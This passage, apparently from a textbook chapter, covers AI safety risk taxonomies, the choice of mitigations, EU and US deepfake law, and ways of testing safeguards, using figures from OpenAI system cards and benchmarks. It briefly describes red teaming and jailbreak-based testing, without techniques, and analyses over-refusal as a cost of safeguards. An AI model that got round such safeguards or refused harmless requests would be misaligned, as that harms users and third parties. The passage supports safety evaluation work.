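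Many benchmarks now use AI models as annotators, and they too can reveal a vague definition. Kim and colleagues gave two such models a reply that mocked delivery workers protesting about their safety. One passed it because it contained no usable instructions, and the other failed it for its contempt. Both standards are sensible, so a definition has to specify whether contempt alone is enough to fail a reply. Changing the marking prompt from English to Korean also changed the verdict on one reply, about using AI to manipulate photographs, from fail to pass.

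High agreement among annotators means only that a definition is clear. If the team had excluded cartoons, the annotators might have agreed just as well, and people could have used cartoons to humiliate their colleagues.

### What developers put on their lists

Developers publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, and system cards, which also cover what the model might do wrong without anyone asking. For example, a usage policy can ban customers from impersonating someone, but the risk that a model copies the user's voice by accident would appear only in a system card.

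Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, compared 16 policies from nine developers line by line. They combined these with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China into a single taxonomy of 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 categories, which are grouped in turn into 16 broader categories and then 4. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turns this taxonomy into a set of tests. The table gives the comparison's findings for four large American developers, as their policies stood in 2024. The coverage figures refer to the 45 categories.

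| Developer | Policies compared | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies of 2023 and 2024 | Over 70% coverage. The 2024 version was less detailed on security and operational risks. |
| Anthropic | Acceptable use policy | Over 70% coverage. |
| Google | General policy and the policy for its open Gemma models | Lower coverage than OpenAI or Anthropic. The two policies used the same language on security and operational risks. |
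| Meta | Terms for Meta AI and the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Lower coverage than OpenAI or Anthropic. The licences were more detailed than the terms on security and operational risks. |

The comparison does not include xAI, the developer of Grok. Zeng and colleagues also warn against treating coverage as a measure of safety. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, covered the most categories, but some of the risks in its policies, such as "subverting state power", reflect government censorship. A company can also list a risk without doing much about it.

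The differences over voice and identity appear in system cards. OpenAI classes unapproved voices and speaker identification as safety risks, while Google classes its live translator's voice changes as a quality limitation. Searching the two companies' lists of safety risks for "voice" would therefore make OpenAI's models look more dangerous than Google's, even though OpenAI may only have classified a similar fault differently.

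### Public lists

The MLCommons list is the most widely shared public taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team developed the first version over 10 weeks by reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies, interviewing 12 experts from civil society and writing test prompts to refine the definitions. If a category is hard to write prompts for, its definition is probably too vague.

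The current 12 hazards fall into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialized advice.

None of these hazards is specific to voices or likenesses. Of the GPT-4o categories, copyrighted content falls under intellectual property and erotic speech under sexual content. Speaker identification comes closest to privacy, but that hazard concerns details that could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security, such as a home address or a password. It might cover naming an anonymous whistleblower, but probably not a stranger on a podcast. Unauthorized voice generation fits only when someone uses the voice for something else on the list, such as fraud,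 so no hazard applies if the model copies a user's voice by accident.

MLCommons is extending its tests to images. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot set of more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The project adapts the 12 hazards to each region instead of just translating them, because ideas of harmful content differ between regions. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) sets a target of at least six regions in East and South Asia. A separate draft benchmark uses the same hazard list to test whether users can get around a model's safeguards with text and images. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists English as the only language for that text-and-image test. The model replies in text in all these tests, so they can't show whether it would produce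 a harmful picture or voice.

Uni-SafeBench covers images as both input and output. Peng and colleagues wrote or adapted 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks, including answering questions about images, generating images and editing them. Their six categories are privacy leaks, biased opinions, toxic content, sensitive topics, unethical activities, and harm to body or mind. They divide these into 16 subcategories, each with a definition, a boundary and keywords.

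The benchmark leaves three subcategories out of image generation. Psychological manipulation usually takes several turns of conversation, which a still picture cannot convey. For dishonest behaviour, such as cheating in an exam, the danger lies in the advice, not in a picture of someone cheating. Peng and colleagues exclude biased opinions because people interpret bias in images so differently that annotators would struggle to agree.

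The exclusion of bias is the most debatable, because a harm can be real even if annotators find it hard to mark. Lee and colleagues' examples of what testers should look for include an image that associates a nationality with crime. The argument for excluding manipulation holds only for still images. A spoken conversation can apply pressure over many turns, so a developer that adds a voice has to review the exclusions again.

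UniSAFE has a separate list of categories for each kind of output, with seven for images and nine for text. Cybersecurity, privacy and economic harm are only on the text list. Legal rights, which include a person's control over their own likeness, are only on the image list. Separate lists keep each definition concrete, but a list can leave out a harm that its kind of output can cause. For example, a generated picture of a letter can show someone's home address, but the image list has no privacy category.

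Here is where the train request would go in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Closest category | What the category misses |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Sex-related crimes, if it counts as harassment; otherwise sexual content | The use of her likeness |
| Uni-SafeBench | Sex-related content | That she is a real person. The privacy subcategories cover personal records, financial data and public figures. |
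| UniSAFE | Explicit sexual descriptions, on the text list | Her face. The likeness rule is on the image list and concerns advertising and endorsements. |
| KSAFE-MM | Sexual content, which includes objectifying people | Her rights. The privacy category concerns the disclosure of information about someone. |

None of these benchmarks tests generated speech or video, so the request unsurprisingly fits them badly. If the developer of a video generator adopted any of the four lists unchanged, they would probably file the request under sex and fail to consider the stranger.

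KSAFE-MM shows how much the examples inside a category matter. Kim and colleagues first adapted questions from MM-SafetyBench into Korean, but found that only 8 to 10% of the items depended on culture. For a second set, they developed 533 topics from 98 social issues in South Korea and posts on a Korean online forum. One privacy topic is working out where someone lives from the neighbourhood check on a second-hand marketplace app, and one self-harm topic is the suicides of tenants who lost their rental deposits to fraud. They also found that one model falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising. The category names could come from almost any country's list, and a team working only from the names would be unlikely to think of these cases.

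### A shared list or a fitted one

The main argument for a shared list of categories is that it makes models easier to compare. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that comparison is hard because developers often use their own categories. If one company reports a 2% failure rate for "harmful audio" and another reports 3% for "voice misuse", nobody can tell which model is safer. A shared list also makes it harder for a developer to leave out a category in which its model does badly.

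The case for a fitted list is that products differ, and a standard reflects the products it was written for. AILuminate was written for general-purpose text chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues present its physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum and expect some companies to be stricter. MLCommons itself began by writing a new taxonomy because no existing one fitted its benchmark.

People who adopt a standard often change it. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues for using a public standard rather than an improvised list. It groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories for a small classifier, but extends two of those categories beyond the standard. One combines two privacy hazards with leaks of confidential company information, a hazard that no public standard included. A reader who sees only that category can't tell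 whether the classifier flagged a corporate leak or an exposed home address.

A developer can get most of the benefit of both by keeping its own list and recording which standard hazard, if any, each entry belongs to. This works best if the developer's entries are narrower than the standard's, because it can then combine their results for comparison and still keep the detail. The entry for the train request could count towards AILuminate's sex-related crimes and still keep its own rule about real people. Unauthorized voice generation would have no match, so the developer would have to define, test and report it separately.

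## Choosing which risks to mitigate and by what means

The voice assistant with a camera has a risk in almost every cell of its grid, and red teaming will find more. The team can't give all of them equal attention before release, and each safeguard also causes some over-refusal, so the team has to choose which risks to mitigate and how strongly.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | Question | Example from the voice assistant |
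|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is a single case, and can anyone undo it? | A stalker who learns his ex-partner's new street may attack her. |
| Likelihood | How often will it happen, given how people use the product? | Far more people will ask for help with a medicine label than will try to unmask a whistleblower. |
| Marginal risk | What does the new ability add to what a text model or another tool already allows? | A fraudster can already get a synthetic voice elsewhere for his fake bank voicemail. |
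| Who bears the harm | Did the person harmed choose to use the product? | The people at the next table in the café didn't. |
| Cost to legitimate users | Who loses out if the product refuses? | A deaf customer may need the same lip-reading that the eavesdropper wants. |
| Legal duty | Has a law already settled the matter? | A manager asks which of his staff sound unhappy in a recorded meeting. EU law bans most AI systems that infer emotions at work. |

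One way to choose which risks to mitigate first is to multiply each risk's severity by its likelihood and start with the highest score. Suppose people ask the assistant to read two million medicine labels a month, and it gets the dose wrong once in 2,000 readings, or 1,000 times. If 1% of those errors lead someone to take a harmful amount, ten people are hurt. In the same month, 20 stalkers ask where a photograph of a street was taken, ten get the right answer, and one of them attacks somebody. On these figures, misread labels do more harm.

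But refusing to read medicine labels would be a mistake, because blind users would have to ask a neighbour or rely on an older reading app. If those get the dose wrong once in 1,000 readings, the assistant halves the number of injuries. It would be better for the assistant to keep reading labels and ask for a second photo whenever the print is unclear. Refusing to locate residential streets would do much less harm, since it would mainly affect people curious about an old snapshot. The team would therefore apply the stricter rule to locating streets, even though stalkers' requests cause less harm in total than misread labels.

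Harm to bystanders is easy to underrate because bystanders don't file complaints or leave ratings. When OpenAI described the risk of speaker identification in GPT-4o, it was particularly concerned about private individuals and about public figures in obscure recordings. However, it gave no severity or likelihood scores for any of the voice risks, so outsiders can see what it decided but not how it weighed the considerations.

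### Marginal risk, measured and judged

OpenAI tested one risk of speech, that a talking model might be unusually good at changing people's political opinions. It had already tested GPT-4o's text by comparing AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in 3 of 12 cases, which put text just over the line from low to medium risk.

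For voice, OpenAI instead surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Participants either listened to an audio clip of GPT-4o or a human, or had a conversation with one of them, and the researchers measured the effect on their hypothetical party preference. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, the measured effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. Participants then heard clips arguing for the other side, to limit any lasting influence.

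OpenAI fixed its thresholds before seeing the results, which made them harder to adjust afterwards, and it rated voice as low risk. The finding suggests that a single conversation poses little risk, but a campaign whose volunteers hold 2,000 conversations a day might use a voice model to hold 200,000. If each had 65% of the effect of a human conversation, together they would shift as much opinion as 130,000 human conversations.

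The experiment also didn't measure what speech adds to text, because it compared the model with human speakers. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same argument from the same model to two groups, one reading it and the other listening. Comparing the two ratings doesn't show the effect of the voice either, because the text and voice studies measured different outcomes. Red teamers also worried that false information might be more convincing in an emotional voice. OpenAI cited the persuasion study in response, but that study measured party preferences, so it doesn't show whether people are more likely to believe a conspiracy theory when they hear it.

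By contrast, OpenAI's stricter rule for erotic and violent speech rests on judgment alone, as the company reported no experiment on whether such material does more harm when spoken. This approach is defensible because a proper test would expose volunteers to distressing recordings, and a general-purpose assistant can do without erotica at launch. But it also stops a novelist from hearing a love scene read back and a producer from trying out a fight for a radio play. Without a measurement, nobody knows how much harm the rule prevents.

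A team that relies on judgment should record that it did so and what evidence would change its mind. For erotic speech, that evidence might be complaints from a small group of adults given access. Without this record, a precaution taken for one launch can become permanent because nobody remembers the reason for it.

### What early testing changed for GPT-Live

Early tests can also correct a team's guesses about how likely each risk is. After OpenAI's first round of red teaming on GPT-Live, its priorities included sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. Voice cloning and impersonation needed less work because the model complied with OpenAI's policy on them by default.

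This differs from the GPT-4o list, where unauthorized voice generation came first and was addressed with both special training and its own classifier. A team planning GPT-Live from the old list could easily have spent most of its time on that risk. But the problems that needed attention also occur in text chatbots, so a new risk isn't necessarily urgent.

The result lowers the estimated likelihood of a copied voice but not its severity. OpenAI gave no failure rates from that first round and didn't explain why the model complied. Later training could also change behaviour that was acceptable in the first round, so those risks still need testing before release.

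### Thresholds for severe harm

For the most severe harms, such as those from biological weapons, OpenAI uses capability thresholds instead of weighing risk against convenience in each case. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The threshold makes it harder to accept a small chance of mass casualties in exchange for a more convenient product, although people at the company still decide what counts as sufficient.

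The image generators show how this works when the evidence is uncertain. When the bioweapons expert found a few potentially helpful infographics from ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI did not conclude that the model had reached the High threshold. It chose its safeguards as if the model had, which meant four things:

- It wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images.
- A separate AI model, trained to reason about safety policies, checks everything that goes into and comes out of the generator against this policy. Generation stops if it finds a violation.
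- Automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of biological misuse in past conversations.
- OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

A text policy needs adapting for images because a picture can convey information through its layout, with few words for a text filter to catch. OpenAI tested the checking model on 772 images in this risk category. It reported precision and recall comparable to those of its text safeguards but published neither figure, so readers can't tell how many ordinary biology diagrams the system blocks.

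For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests it normally gives to language models. It asked the generator to draw an image showing its working and a final answer, then graded only the answer. Both models in the series scored below the High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

This was sensible because the later test measured whether the generator could answer questions correctly, whereas the expert had judged whether a finished infographic might be useful to someone with bad intentions. A generator could do badly on the questions and still draw a helpful diagram from information the user supplied. However, a developer that never removes a safeguard after a reassuring result will accumulate restrictions.

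OpenAI also changed what it tested. It saw no evidence of meaningful cyber risk in Images 2.0, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would let anyone scale up cyberattacks. Five months later, it tested the next version for cyber capability anyway.

### The menu of mitigations

Once a team has chosen a risk to mitigate, it can act at several points, from collecting the training data to dealing with a customer who breaks the rules.

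| Means | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model may never learn the ability, so no clever prompt can bring it out. | The filter can't tell how someone will use what the model learns. |
| Training the model to refuse | The refusal applies in every product, and the model can explain it. | Persistent users may get past it, and the model may refuse too much. |
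| Training it to hedge or offer a safer version | Honest users still get something useful. | A user can ignore a warning. |
| Blocking inputs | The harmful output never exists. | A harmless-looking request can produce a harmful result. |
| Blocking outputs | The check covers what the model actually made, including accidents. | Part of a spoken answer may already have reached the user. |
| Withholding an ability | It works even against attacks that nobody has thought of. | Every honest user loses the ability too. |
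| Marking outputs as AI-generated | Other people can check an image or recording after it leaves the product. | The mark does nothing to stop a harmful output. |
| Acting against accounts | Reviewers can spot a pattern across many requests that look harmless singly. | Some harm has usually happened by then, and the user may open another account. |

OpenAI filtered child sexual abuse material, hateful and violent content, and dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of GPT-4o's training data. It also removed explicit images from the image-generation data and reduced the amount of personal information. It made a digital fingerprint of each image that artists had opted out of training, then used the fingerprints to find and delete every copy in the data.

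Filtering training data suits material that the model doesn't need to learn from, but not voice copying, because the recordings that cause that fault also teach the model to speak.

**Refusing, hedging and transforming.** Refusing suits requests where any useful answer does harm, such as a request to name a whistleblower. Hedging works when uncertainty is the main problem. Transforming a request helps when the user has a legitimate aim but has asked for something unsafe. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In OpenAI's tests, this mode produced far fewer images that broke its content rules than the standard mode did.

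**Blocking.** Images 2.0 runs checks at three stages. A classifier reads the request before it goes to the generator, then the safety model checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and finally it checks the finished image. The checks overlap, but each can catch what the others miss. In Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the prompt and the uploaded picture to detect malicious edits. A case like the train request needs this because the woman's portrait looks harmless without the man's instructions.

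A classifier's coverage also depends on whether it checks the user's words or the model's. GPT-4o's dedicated safeguard against erotic speech checks only the user's words, so it would catch a request for an erotic story, but not a romance that the model made erotic without being asked.

Developers can mitigate some risks by withholding an ability. OpenAI barred GPT-4o from singing in its limited first release. This was a blunt measure, but a developer can easily lift such a ban once better safeguards are ready. GPT-Live's voice models can't run code and have little access to tools except through the stronger models they call on, which limits the cyberattacks they could assist. OpenAI plans to reassess the safeguards before giving them more tools.

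**Marking.** OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, a standard record of an image's origin, to the output of Images 2.5. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind embedded in the picture. The two complement each other because metadata can hold more detail but is lost in a screenshot. Neither would help the victim of the fake bank voicemail, who has no reason to run a detector.

**Enforcement.** Besides ending a GPT-Live call, OpenAI can give worse service to people who repeatedly abuse the product, and act against individual users. This requires monitoring conversations, which intrudes on everyone else's privacy. Developers that let people download a model and run it on their own computers can't use enforcement, so they have to rely more on data filters and training.

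Most serious risks need more than one of these mitigations. For the stalker, the team might combine a trained refusal with account monitoring, because someone who uploads 30 photographs of one woman's surroundings is easier to recognise than someone who uploads a single photograph. For the café, it might withhold lip-reading at launch and work with deaf customers on a version that helps them follow their own conversations. For the medicine label, the model only needs to read more accurately and ask for a clearer picture, so the team doesn't need a refusal or a block.

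### What the law makes compulsory

The team has no choice about some of these entries because a law has settled them. The rules differ in whom they bind, and two of the best-known documents are voluntary. This is the position in December 2026:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original bans | Developers, sellers and professional users of AI systems | Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons; sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | In application since February 2, 2025 |
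| EU AI Act, bans added in 2026 | The same | Realistic sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without their consent; child sexual abuse material | In application since December 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, marking duty | Developers of systems that generate content | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | From August 2, 2026 for new systems and December 2, 2026 for older ones |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers that sign it | For the most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Voluntary, though it is a way to meet duties that the Act imposes |
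| US Take It Down Act | Platforms that host users' content | Intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes | In force |
| US generative AI profile, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Nobody | Twelve suggested risks, among them data privacy, intellectual property, and obscene or abusive content | Voluntary |

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

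**Sexual deepfakes.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the two newest bans to the AI Act. They followed an outcry earlier in the year, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

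The bans cover general-purpose generators as well as apps built for undressing people. A general-purpose generator breaks the law if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Any company that offers a capable image, video or voice generator in the EU therefore needs an entry for these harms in its risk taxonomy. The EU leaves the choice of safeguards open. Its examples include data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, nearly all of which are listed above. The safeguards must match the state of the art, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028.

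The legal boundary is narrower than the entry the team wrote for the train request:

- The law covers intimate body parts and sexually explicit activity. A clip in which the stranger reads a suggestive script with her clothes on might fall outside it, but the team's entry includes it.
- The law excludes cartoonish depictions of a person's body. The team decided to include recognisable drawings.
- The law allows such material if the person depicted has given explicit consent. The team refuses even the adult performer who uploads her own photograph. A company that wanted to serve her would need a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

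The law also covers audio, so sexually explicit speech in a real person's cloned voice could break it. A voice product therefore needs the entry as much as a video generator does. Developers also have to take care when testing, because the European Union accepts red teaming for child sexual abuse material as a legitimate purpose only where national law provides a defence for it.

The EU AI Act's original bans overlap with OpenAI's list of traits that GPT-4o refuses to infer. Both the biometric ban and the list cover race, religious beliefs, political attributes and sexual preference, but the list also includes traits such as intelligence and criminal history. The Act treats emotion recognition and biometric categorisation that it does not ban as high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management and technical documentation. The 2026 amendments postponed those duties to December 2,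 2027.

A generator's output must carry a machine-readable mark showing that it is artificial, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover. Marking is therefore a legal requirement for a voice product as well as a possible mitigation, whether or not the team thinks it does much good.

For the most advanced models, the code of practice can lead a developer to cover a risk category that it has dropped from its own list. In 2024, persuasion was one of the four areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. By 2026, the framework tracked only biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices align with the code and with a Californian law, and this document covers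 harmful manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges in it that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone who reads only one of them could wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not assess manipulation, or that it treats manipulation like a biological threat.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report platforms to the agency if they fail to do so. Platforms must also remove copies, according to agency advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). This duty applies after someone has shared an image, so it doesn't require the developer of an image generator to refuse to create the image. A company that runs both a generator and a social network has to plan for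 removal as well as prevention.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had pointed to the same gap in Europe in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They supported a ban on creating sexual deepfakes because existing EU rules mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms.

Bans may be enforced late or challenged in court. The Brussels Times reported that in the week before the EU ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. In the United States, Minnesota passed its own ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, condemned the apps but argued in July 2026 that the Minnesota law was far too broad and clearly violated free speech. A developer that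 copied its boundary from that law might have to redraw it after a court ruling. If it bases the boundary on harm to the person depicted, it can keep its own definition and record separately which parts each law requires.

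## Testing whether a mitigation works

A developer has trained its video generator to refuse requests for sexual clips of real people, and has added a classifier that checks each request and each finished clip. The developer now has to find out how often someone seeking such a clip would still get one, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

### Designing the test

The team collects 400 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The most useful are pairs that differ in one respect. One pair uses the same photograph of a female stranger, first with a sexual script and then with "happy birthday". Another uses the same love scene, first with a colleague's face and then with an invented character. A model that has learned to refuse all photographs of women, instead of learning the actual rule, will wrongly refuse the birthday prompt. The team also keeps these prompts out of the training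 data, since otherwise the model might pass by memorising them.

The team then runs all 400 prompts on the model from before and after the training, each time with the classifier off and on. Suppose it gets these results:

| Version tested | Harmful requests that produced a violating clip (of 200) | Harmless requests refused or blocked (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, classifier off | 150 | 2 |
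| Before training, classifier on | 45 | 10 |
| After training, classifier off | 30 | 12 |
| After training, classifier on | 12 | 19 |

The last row describes the finished product, which fails on 6% of the harmful requests. If the team ran only that test, it wouldn't know how much the training and the classifier each contribute. That matters to a company that builds the bare model into its own app, where the failure rate would be 15%. The drawback, shown in the right-hand column, is that over-refusals rise from 2 to 19.

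The classifier stops 105 of the 150 violating clips from the untrained model, or 70%, but only 18 of the 30 from the trained one, or 60%. The training probably taught the model to refuse blatant requests but not subtle ones, which produce clips that are also harder for the classifier to catch. A classifier's recall therefore depends on which model's output it is checking.

Small tests also give only rough estimates of the failure rate. If a model fails 12 of 200 attempts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. Even if it passes all n attempts, the team can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 attempts and 0.03% for 10,000.

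For speaker identification, OpenAI published before-and-after scores for both the requests GPT-4o should refuse and those it should answer. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. Correct answers, such as naming the source of a famous quotation, also rose, from 70% to 83%, so the model didn't improve its refusals by refusing everything. For inferences about a speaker's traits, OpenAI published a single accuracy figure covering both the questions GPT-4o should refuse and those it should answer with a hedge, so readers can't tell which kind of mistake remained.

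### Where the prompts come from

A team that tests a voice product can get its prompts from several places:

| Source | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks saved from red teaming | They have already worked on some version of the model. | The developer may have trained the model against these exact attacks. |
| Text tests read out by a synthetic voice | The developer already has thousands of them and can compare the results with text. | They contain no harms that depend on sound. |
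| Prompts generated from the developer's policies | They can cover rare dangers and cases close to a boundary. | They omit harms that no policy mentions, and real people seldom speak so neatly. |
| Recordings of real users | They contain hesitation, context and persistence. | The developer needs permission to use them, and rare dangers hardly appear. |
| Known jailbreaks added to other prompts | They show whether a determined user can get past the training. | They don't cover tricks that nobody has published yet. |

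A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a test in which the company inserted known jailbreaks into its ordinary tests for prohibited content and graded the answers the same way.

Developers often combine these sources. OpenAI turned what GPT-4o's red teamers found into repeatable tests, and in some cases generated artificial prompts to explore a finding further. It also reran some of the red teamers' material in different voices to check that a mitigation didn't depend on who was speaking.

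Tests become less informative as models improve. By 2025, OpenAI's standard tests for prohibited content had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show much further progress. The company added a harder set, based on real conversations in which its existing models had given less than ideal answers.

Testing on prompts chosen because the old model failed on them can make the new model look safer than the old one even when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer collects 100 prompts on which the old model failed, the old model will score close to 0% on them and the new one about 90%. To avoid this, a developer could include prompts that it chose without looking at either model's answers.

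### Turning text tests into speech

When OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o's voice for release, it had many text tests but few spoken ones. It converted the text tests into speech with Voice Engine, played them to GPT-4o and graded the words of each reply. It graded the audio only when a test was about the sound itself, such as whether the model copied a voice. This quickly gave OpenAI a large set of spoken tests, and the company found that refusals learned from text mostly carried over to speech.

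OpenAI also described the method's limits. Some text doesn't work as speech, such as equations, code and anything that relies on spacing or symbols. OpenAI skipped or rewrote these prompts, reasoning that people rarely say such things to a voice assistant. Speech synthesis can also introduce errors. If the synthetic voice garbles a drug's name and GPT-4o gives advice about a different drug, the test counts that as GPT-4o's mistake.

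A larger problem is that synthetic speech may not sound like the people who use the product. OpenAI tested accents separately, using Voice Engine to generate speech from 27 English voice samples by speakers from a wide range of countries. GPT-4o did marginally worse on knowledge and common-sense questions with these voices than with OpenAI's preset ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Overall, its refusals didn't vary with the voice. All the samples were in English, so the results don't cover someone speaking Hindi with a regional accent.

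The tests also lacked variation in intonation and emotion, background noise, and people talking over one another. For example, a user might say "I'm going to bed now, thanks for everything" cheerfully, or slowly while crying. The synthetic voice would probably read both the same way, so a test that uses it can't show whether GPT-4o detects the second user's distress. The lack of background noise also matters because OpenAI had already seen signs that noise weakened the safeguards.

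Grading a spoken reply from its transcript can miss problems in the audio. The words may be harmless while the audio contains a sound effect or an unfamiliar voice. A grader who reads "No!" can't know that GPT-4o said it in the tester's own voice. OpenAI therefore used separate classifiers on the audio alongside the transcript. But each classifier detects only what it was built to find, so one for unapproved voices won't detect a sneering tone.

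### GPT-Live's recordings and edge cases

Two years later, OpenAI tested GPT-Live with real recordings from Advanced Voice Mode as well as synthetic speech. It compared GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, and GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, with the models they replaced. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means safer responses. These are the results for the real recordings:

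| Category | Advanced Voice Mode | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The second set, made up of artificial prompts read out by a synthetic voice, also covered hate and gore:

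| Category | Advanced Voice Mode | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

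The larger Advanced Voice Mode model scored 0.96 on sexual content with the real recordings and 0.76 with the synthetic prompts, because the two sets contain different kinds of request. OpenAI wrote the synthetic prompts to target policy boundaries and rare cases, concentrating on areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. Few people in the recordings are likely to have made such requests.

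The mix of prompts alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose the model fails on 2% of ordinary sexual requests and 40% of hard ones. If 5% of the prompts in a set are hard, it scores 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.96. If 58% are hard, it scores 0.42 × 0.98 + 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.76, with no change in its behavior.

The 0.96 is still surprisingly high for a set built around cases that the older models had handled less than ideally. One possible reason is that OpenAI tested the latest versions of those models, which may have improved since users made the recordings. An answer can also be clumsy or unhelpful without being unsafe.

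OpenAI warns that a strong result on the synthetic set may not carry over to real conversations, and the mental health scores are an example. GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.57 to 0.84 on the synthetic prompts but stayed at 0.90 on the real recordings. A developer with only the synthetic set would have reported a large improvement. The gains on illicit behaviour look more reliable because they are large in both tables. However, OpenAI's choice of recordings may have disadvantaged the older models and so exaggerated some of the gains.

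The test may also have lost the users' tone of voice. OpenAI describes transcribing the recordings, generating a response and then grading it, but doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live heard the audio or received only the transcript. A transcript would still preserve the users' wording and persistence.

Neither table gives an over-refusal score. A model that refused every request for illicit help would score a perfect 1.00 in that row, even if it also refused legitimate questions from a locksmith's apprentice. OpenAI had published over-refusal scores for GPT-4o's voice, so the newer card is less informative on this point.

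### From test scores to real use

OpenAI states that neither set of scores reflects how GPT-Live performs across real traffic. To work out the rate of harm in real use, a developer would need to know how common each kind of request is:

rate of harm = sum over all kinds of request of (share of conversations × failure rate)

If 5% of sexual requests are hard, the model that fails on 2% of ordinary sexual requests and 40% of hard ones would fail on 3.9% of them overall. If one conversation in 200 contains a sexual request, about one conversation in 5,000 would go wrong in this way. The two test sets would have given failure rates of 4% and 24%. The true rate for the product could be lower than one in 5,000 if a classifier stops some of the bad answers, or higher if people learn which requests work and share them.

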